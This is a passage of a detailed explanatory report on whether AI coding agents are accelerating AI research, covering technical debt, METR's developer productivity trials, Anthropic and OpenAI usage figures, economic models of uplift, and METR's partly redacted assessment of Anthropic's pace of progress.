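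*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), also by Borg and colleagues, supports the idea that messy code is harder for AI to work with. They asked language models to reorganise 5,000 Python files without changing what the programs did. The models were more likely to break files that scored badly on a measure of how easily people can understand code. The files were short contest programs, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a large company's codebase.

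Whether debt can cancel the benefit of AI depends on how fast it accumulates compared with how fast models improve. Suppose agents initially make coding s times as fast, further improvements add a fraction g to that speed every month, and growing debt makes each change more expensive by a fraction x every month. After n months,

coding speed = s × ((1 + g) / (1 + x))^n

If AI starts with a twofold speed advantage, debt erodes it by 3% a month and the models never improve, the advantage is gone in just under two years. If the models also improve by 3% a month, the advantage stays twofold, and if they improve faster, it grows. Debt alone causes a stall only if it builds up faster than models get better at coping with it. The two rates aren't independent, though, because agents that write more code can also create debt more quickly.

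Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software that firms shipped. Companies have to maintain any of that extra code they keep. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Hurried reviewers are likely to let more technical debt through.

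AI can also reduce technical debt. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which is why nobody had done it. Repairs that were never worth a team's time, such as merging every duplicated function, become worthwhile when an agent can do them cheaply overnight.

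Newer models also seem to break working code less often. *SWE-CI* (2026) has agents maintain real projects through a long series of changes, covering an average of 233 days of each project's history. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the projects without breaking something that had worked, but two Claude Opus models managed more than half. Agents that avoid breakage may still leave code untidy, but avoiding breakage makes large repairs possible.

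Repairing a codebase automatically is hard because the agent has to know that the repair changed nothing important. An agent that merges two versions of a function needs tests that catch any important difference between them, and AI-written tests are often too loose for that. It also needs to know which differences are deliberate. If a shop's website and invoices apply different discounts, the agent can't tell from the code alone whether that is a mistake or a special rate for business customers. Better models will help most where the intended behaviour is written down, so companies that let agents build systems nobody fully understands may find them expensive to repair even with much better agents.

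Technical debt matters less in AI research than in many other kinds of software work. Researchers throw away much of their experimental code once they have the result, and a trained model doesn't inherit the untidiness of the code that trained it. Debt matters more in software that lasts from one model to the next, such as systems that prepare data, run training across thousands of chips and score the results. Companies can rewrite even these systems if models become good enough, and they have a strong incentive to do so when slow or unreliable software leaves expensive chips idle. Technical debt is therefore more likely to reduce the gains from AI coding than to stop them, unless agents keep adding code to long-lived systems faster than anyone can check it.

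## How much faster does AI make the people who build AI?

AI-written code can save programmers time even if they have to tidy it, so its flaws alone don't show how much faster AI makes the people who build AI. Researchers call this factor uplift. Someone with an uplift of two gets twice as much done with AI as without it. In the best-controlled experiment so far, experienced programmers using the tools of early 2025 had an uplift below one, meaning AI slowed them down. The tools have improved greatly since then, and uplift at the leading AI companies is now probably well above one, but it has become much harder to measure.

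### A trial with the tools of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on large, well-known open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. On those tasks, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

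The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI. The 20% cut in time they estimated would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but the actual 19% increase made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by roughly half.

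The slowdown may have come from the time spent writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. Screen recordings show that the programmers spent more of their time on these tasks when they used AI, and less on writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on the parts of a project that they knew best, where they needed the least help and the model lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

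Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations and found no flaw in the experiment that would explain the slowdown. They did not claim that AI slows programmers in general, and they thought that people starting small projects or working with unfamiliar code might gain a lot. The models used in the trial are also long out of date, as the growth in time horizons since then shows. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much current tools help, but it remains the best evidence that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

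### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

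METR thought these figures were probably too low because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers leave out a few tasks. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two, the whole list takes 16.2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 19%. If the programmer leaves out the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

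METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

A reanalysis supports METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%, though the highest of many noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck. These estimates cover only the tasks people submitted, so they don't measure how much AI would have helped with the rest.

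METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration". This is a reasonable reading of the trial and the interviews, since most of the known problems would make AI look less useful than it was. But the trial doesn't show how large the acceleration was, and METR no longer considers this kind of experiment reliable.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

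Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a few percent before the release of Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high as in 2024, according to Anthropic. The company says this increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

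In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents than about how much they gain from them. In mid-August 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes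 about AI tools, notes that the median had been about $150 in June and climbed steeply from late July. He guesses that staff gained access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These numbers measure how much work people give to agents, not how much of it is useful. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much running time as one that runs for eight hours and succeeds. OpenAI also reports that each researcher who runs experiments was running more of them than at any time since its records began in January 2025. The number of experiments is closer to a measure of research output, but OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so its researchers could probably have run more experiments even without better agents.

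Falling demand for technical help at OpenAI may be better evidence of time saved. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. As far as OpenAI knows, the requests did not move to another channel staffed by people. Agents therefore seem to have removed some delays, but this evidence doesn't give a figure for overall uplift.

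### What people's own estimates measure

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. When asked in several ways how much more useful AI made their work, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the display may be worth much less than a week's work.

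METR suspects that some of Anthropic's respondents counted this kind of extra work when they estimated their productivity. Anthropic tried to prevent this by asking about projects that people would have been doing anyway, but this may be hard to answer after a year in which AI has changed what they choose to do.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people in METR's survey answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to answer.

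In May 2026 METR published a detailed criticism of an earlier Anthropic survey, separate from the poll that produced the fourfold estimate. The main question for the 16 employees surveyed was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on their answers to argue that the model was not close to automating research.

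METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest answer available in the survey was a probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told employees in the introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR adds that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no in its original summary.

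These faults would tend to make the model look less capable, whereas faults in questions about speed tend to make AI look more helpful. So it would be wrong to correct every staff survey downwards by the same amount. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests. For productivity surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who may judge their teams' gains more accurately.

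### If coding became ten times as fast

Amdahl's law, introduced earlier, gives the gain when people keep doing the same mix of work. If coding is half of a researcher's job and becomes ten times as fast, work that used to take ten hours takes five and a half, so the researcher is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

If coding is half of a ten-hour job, the other half still takes five hours even if coding takes no time, so the researcher can never be more than twice as fast. If coding is a quarter of the job, making it ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast.

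The law also provides a check on the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. For a person to do unchanged work four times as fast, AI has to help with at least three quarters of it, even if that part then takes no time. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, it has to be about 83% of the job. This is possible for an engineer who used to write code all day, but less likely for a researcher who spends much of the week in discussions or waiting for experiments.

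But people don't have to keep doing the same mix of work. When code becomes cheap, a researcher can try ten versions of an idea instead of one, or build a tool that makes later experiments easier. Economists often describe such a choice with a Cobb-Douglas function. If coding and other work are equally important, it takes the form

value = √(code × other work)

In this model, the researcher does best to keep spending half the time on coding, even when coding becomes ten times as fast. The researcher then produces ten times as much code and the same amount of other work, and the value rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That is more than Amdahl's law allows because the researcher now produces a mix with a larger share of code, rather than the old mix faster.

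Without AI, all this new work would have taken 5.5 times as long, because the non-coding half would have taken the same time and the coding half ten times as long. The same improvement in coding thus gives three very different measures of uplift.

| Measure of uplift | Coding is half the job | Coding is a quarter of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of work | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Value of the work now done | 3.2 | 1.8 |
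| Time the new work would have taken by hand | 5.5 | 3.3 |

METR (2026) gives an example in which the three measures are increases of 67%, 124% and 200%. Making half the job five times as fast produces these numbers. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) find the same order in a more general model, with value always between the other two. They call luxuries that people take up only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks", and the time saved on these greatly exceeds the value gained.

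Several attempts to measure uplift directly have used the time the new work would have taken by hand, which gives the highest figure of the three measures. METR (2026) analysed records of how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that it sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher responsible thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

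Epoch AI used a similar method on OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the 41 core contributors' individual workdays in the second quarter of 2026 produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. No one could do that much by hand in a day, so unless the estimates are far too high, the engineers must be producing code faster. But the three models' estimates for a typical change differed by a factor of 2.5, and without AI the engineers would have chosen to build less. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved.

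### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work backwards from Anthropic's code output to the value of its researchers' work. He assumed that coding used to take half their time and that AI helped with nothing else. If a line of code is worth as much as before, the Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of

√8 ≈ 2.8

This may look too high, because Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of two when coding is half the job. Kwa replies that this limit assumes each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, which doesn't fit Anthropic's figures. Under that assumption, researchers with instant coding would spend all their time on the other half of the job, so they would do twice as much research and need only twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers merged eight times as much, so either the additional code is worth something or they are wasting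 a lot of effort.

Kwa then varied how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, one in the Cobb-Douglas model, and higher if more code can largely replace other work. With coding g times as fast and half the job to begin with,

uplift = (0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

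Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ, but each value of σ is compatible with eightfold code at only one value of g.

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is almost the same whether or not more code can easily replace other work. If it can't, researchers move their time away from coding. They still produce eight times as much code, so coding must have become extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. If more code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the output. When Kwa also allowed AI to help less with important code than with unimportant code, he got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

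The result is more sensitive to his other assumptions. He assumed that coding was half of the job, based on what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of that figure. If coding were only a quarter of the job, the same Cobb-Douglas reasoning would give 8^0.25, or about 1.7.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers allowed to use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, with a central estimate of 1.8. Adjusting for that reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then eight times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he thinks the newer models are not much wordier.

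Some of the code may be worth very little. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains after correcting for that is nearly worthless, the increase shrinks from 8 times to 2.7 times, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift shrinks to 1.6 times. Anthropic's count also covers its whole codebase, so part of the increase could be in products that don't help research.

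The calculation depends most on people using their time well. Because researchers chose to write the extra code, Kwa infers that it is valuable. But programmers in the 2025 trial chose to use AI in about five out of six of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, even though it slowed them down on average. Coding with agents can also be fun, as Kwa acknowledges, which could lead people to do more of it than their research needs. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

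Kwa's estimate also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI makes that other half of the job only 1.3 times as fast, his basic figure rises from 2.8 to 3.2. An uplift of about two is therefore plausible for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026, but an eightfold increase in code does not guarantee it. Doubling what each researcher achieves would also not double the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of that overall pace at Anthropic.

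### The new limits

As agents take over the parts of the job that are easiest to automate, people spend more of their time on the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and it expects computing power for experiments to matter more as other delays disappear.

Agents also need supervision. Over the six months to July 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This limits how many agents a person can use at once. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention an hour, supervising six takes all of one person's time.

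Human review of code is harder to speed up in this way. Anthropic expects that once Claude writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code and review Claude's instead. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit how fast development can go.

An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. In the same hour, the engineer would have to read eight times as fast or approve seven out of every eight lines unread. Two hours of review at the original pace would still leave three quarters of the code unread.

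Anthropic's automated reviewer helps with this work but would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents, so it can't yet replace people. A company can safely skip human review for a throwaway experiment if a mistake would only waste a few hours of computing time. Skipping it is much riskier for the software that trains and scores the company's models, because a mistake there can affect every experiment that uses it.

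## Is AI development as a whole speeding up because of AI?

AI is probably speeding up AI development at Anthropic, but nobody knows precisely by how much. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and judged that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. METR saw more of the company's internal records than outsiders normally do, but its readers can check little of its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

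### Eleven weeks of access

METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

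Those models matter because a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it, or without ever selling it. METR therefore dated each model from the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from a table of scores. The ECI assumes that

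expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens towards the top, so on the same benchmark a rise from 90% to 95% implies nearly twice as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%. When the best models score close to the maximum on most benchmarks, small differences in their scores and in the assumed shape of the curve have a large effect on the index.

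In its main analysis, METR found that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

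Lorica notes that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be a recovery from a slow period. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that Anthropic had made relatively slow progress before late 2025.

Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", using the redacted evidence as well as AECI, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. A speedup of 1.3 times would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between model generations, while 3 times would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in three.

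### Separating AI from computing power

A model can improve because its developer trains it with more computing power or because better methods get more out of the same amount. Researchers combine the two as

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

A compute multiplier of ten means new methods reach a given capability with a tenth of the computation it used to take. If training compute triples every year, it contributes the same amount to progress each year, so it can explain an acceleration only if it starts to grow faster. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration.

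Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. His account makes METR's conclusion more plausible, but it doesn't establish whether people or AI made the algorithmic progress.

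Other causes are harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

METR's own estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a subjective judgement, not a calculation. On the simplest reading, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without it.

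METR thought that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic had similarly attributed the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers in the spring, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the company's figures for Claude Mythos Preview. If both judgements are right, the effect of those advances faded at about the time AI's help grew large enough to replace it. That is possible, since AI's abilities grew quickly over the same months, but it is more complicated than a single cause, and there is little public evidence for it.

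AI progress can speed up when people develop a new training method, even if AI does not contribute to the research. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

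Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. A company also uses computing power to test ideas on a small scale before it trains a full model. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for these extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His objection holds even if training compute didn't grow faster, because the extra chips would be used for experiments.

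Part of this dispute is about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips for experiments. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, the acceleration needed both. But separating their effects matters, because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when the supply of chips stops growing.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know which kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't see the reasons for the 80% estimate or most of the analysis of what might slow progress.

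Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is believable, because a precise account of what made research faster would help competitors. But readers need the same information to judge whether hiring or a new training method could explain the acceleration. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

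METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the different pieces. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold such data while telling the public that AI may soon double its pace of progress, and points out that OpenAI has published more.

### The risk report from August

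Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Overall AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

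Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

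No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

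In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that Anthropic argued only about whether a model could automate research completely, and overlooked a large acceleration that might come earlier. By the autumn, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

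### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because researchers supply only some of what progress requires. Cotra estimates the size of the researchers' speedup in three steps.

The first step separates methods from training compute. Suppose better methods supplied a share f of earlier progress, and training compute keeps growing as before. To double overall progress, methods then have to improve

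1 + 1/f times as fast

If f is one half, they have to improve three times as fast, and if f is two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, as coding and other work did in the earlier example:

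progress in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI doesn't change how fast experiment compute grows, making progress in methods 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour required rises with the square of the speedup.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that works faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Leaving computing power aside, suppose a research team used to need 50% more labour every year to keep up a steady rate of progress. At twice the rate, it meets two years' worth of harder problems in one year and needs 125% more labour, since 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If hiring still supplies only 50% more, the uplift from AI also has to grow by 50%, so an uplift of 7 would have to reach about 10.5 a year later. Cotra's rough figure for October 2026 is 10.

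This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. It is also an extreme claim. Cotra means that researchers work as if each calendar day gave them ten days for thinking and meetings as well as coding. That is a bigger gain than giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, since ten people get in each other's way. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold uplift of this kind very unlikely.

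Running the first two steps backwards gives the overall acceleration that a particular uplift would produce, before ideas get harder to find.

| Uplift in research labour | Methods were half of earlier progress | Methods were two thirds | Methods were nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Kwa estimated an uplift from coding of about 2.5 times, based on Anthropic's output in the spring. That would speed up AI development overall by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which is at the low end of what METR considered possible. Kaplan's account also suggests a smaller uplift than Cotra's. He didn't say exactly what share of earlier progress came from methods, but if it was nine tenths, an uplift of slightly more than four times would have been enough to double the pace at first.

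The assumption about experiments matters just as much. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. With fixed compute, making progress in methods 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times as much labour. If experiment compute grows in proportion to labour, it takes only 2.5 times as much. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore holds only if Anthropic did not give its faster researchers many more chips than it otherwise would have.

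A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a partial check. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Everyone did the same task, so participants could not inflate the result by choosing work that suited AI. However, the experiment compared two models and did not compare either with people working alone. For Fable 5 to provide a tenfold uplift on this task, Opus 4.6 would need to provide about a 5.5-fold uplift. That seems high for a model released in February 2026, though Anthropic's staff had stronger models than Fable 5 by October. The experiment was also a pilot on a single task with a clear numerical goal.

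### A single jump or a lasting change

Released models alone can be read as showing a less dramatic change. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public scores fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with progress at the same rate before and after. Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, which was previously Anthropic's best. A company can move to a larger class only occasionally, so a jump of this kind would not imply that later models will also arrive faster.

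The unreleased models make it less likely that there was one jump followed by progress at the old rate. In that case, each new model would have tended to lower the estimated acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate instead rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models.

Progress may have both jumped and accelerated. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and let the slope change too. In that fit, progress was 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it, or 1.69 times if the slope changed ten weeks later, once researchers had had time to use the model. dprkay's best guess is that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two times only recently. These are informal fits to a handful of points, but they suggest that allowing for a jump would still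 leave some acceleration, though less than METR estimated.

### Whether the index measures the right thing

AECI can mislead even if the trend line fitted to it is correct. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, different reasonable selections of benchmarks gave different results, and few tests connected Anthropic's internal scores with public ones. Companies may also choose their training tasks with these benchmarks in mind. A constant amount of such tuning would raise the scores without making them grow faster than before, so it could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had done more of it since October 2025, which nobody outside the company can check.

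The index can also miss real progress. An internal model that Anthropic called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks the score understates the model's value for research, and guesses that Anthropic had not given it many general skills because it was intended only for internal use.

A more basic limitation is that METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, so Eryk Salvaggio's doubt that success on checkable tasks shows other abilities is relevant here. Naam likewise argues that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut problems over the messiness of real work. If Anthropic's models have improved more slowly at choosing and interpreting experiments, then they have not become more useful for research at twice the old rate.

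Revenue is a rough alternative measure, since customers also pay for messy work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of it, which can happen without any single company growing faster.

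Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest public share sale ever. Investors may pay more for a company whose products help improve themselves. But the finding could bring regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The company's public estimate in August was also lower than METR's.

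METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models. The larger risk of bias comes from the data, because Anthropic could refuse individual requests and chose what to publish.

### Faster discoveries outside the companies

If AI speeds up research in general, publicly recorded discoveries should also come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change around January 2026 in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

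The change was clear in cybersecurity. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of these. The count for the web browser Firefox rose from 210 in all of 2025 to 342 by the same point in 2026. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly. Many of the additional discoveries may be minor, or attackers may not have had time to use them.

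Mathematics had also sped up by August, though METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers to the main public archive roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their importance. AI had also helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. These figures are already out of date. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

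Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It followed seven long-running efforts, including the chess program Stockfish, software for planning and scheduling problems, and two contests to train small AI models as quickly as possible. In one contest, which uses a small language model called nanoGPT, competitors credited AI with five improvements, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. In the other, an AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, which was not an unusually large improvement for that contest. Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate, and its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

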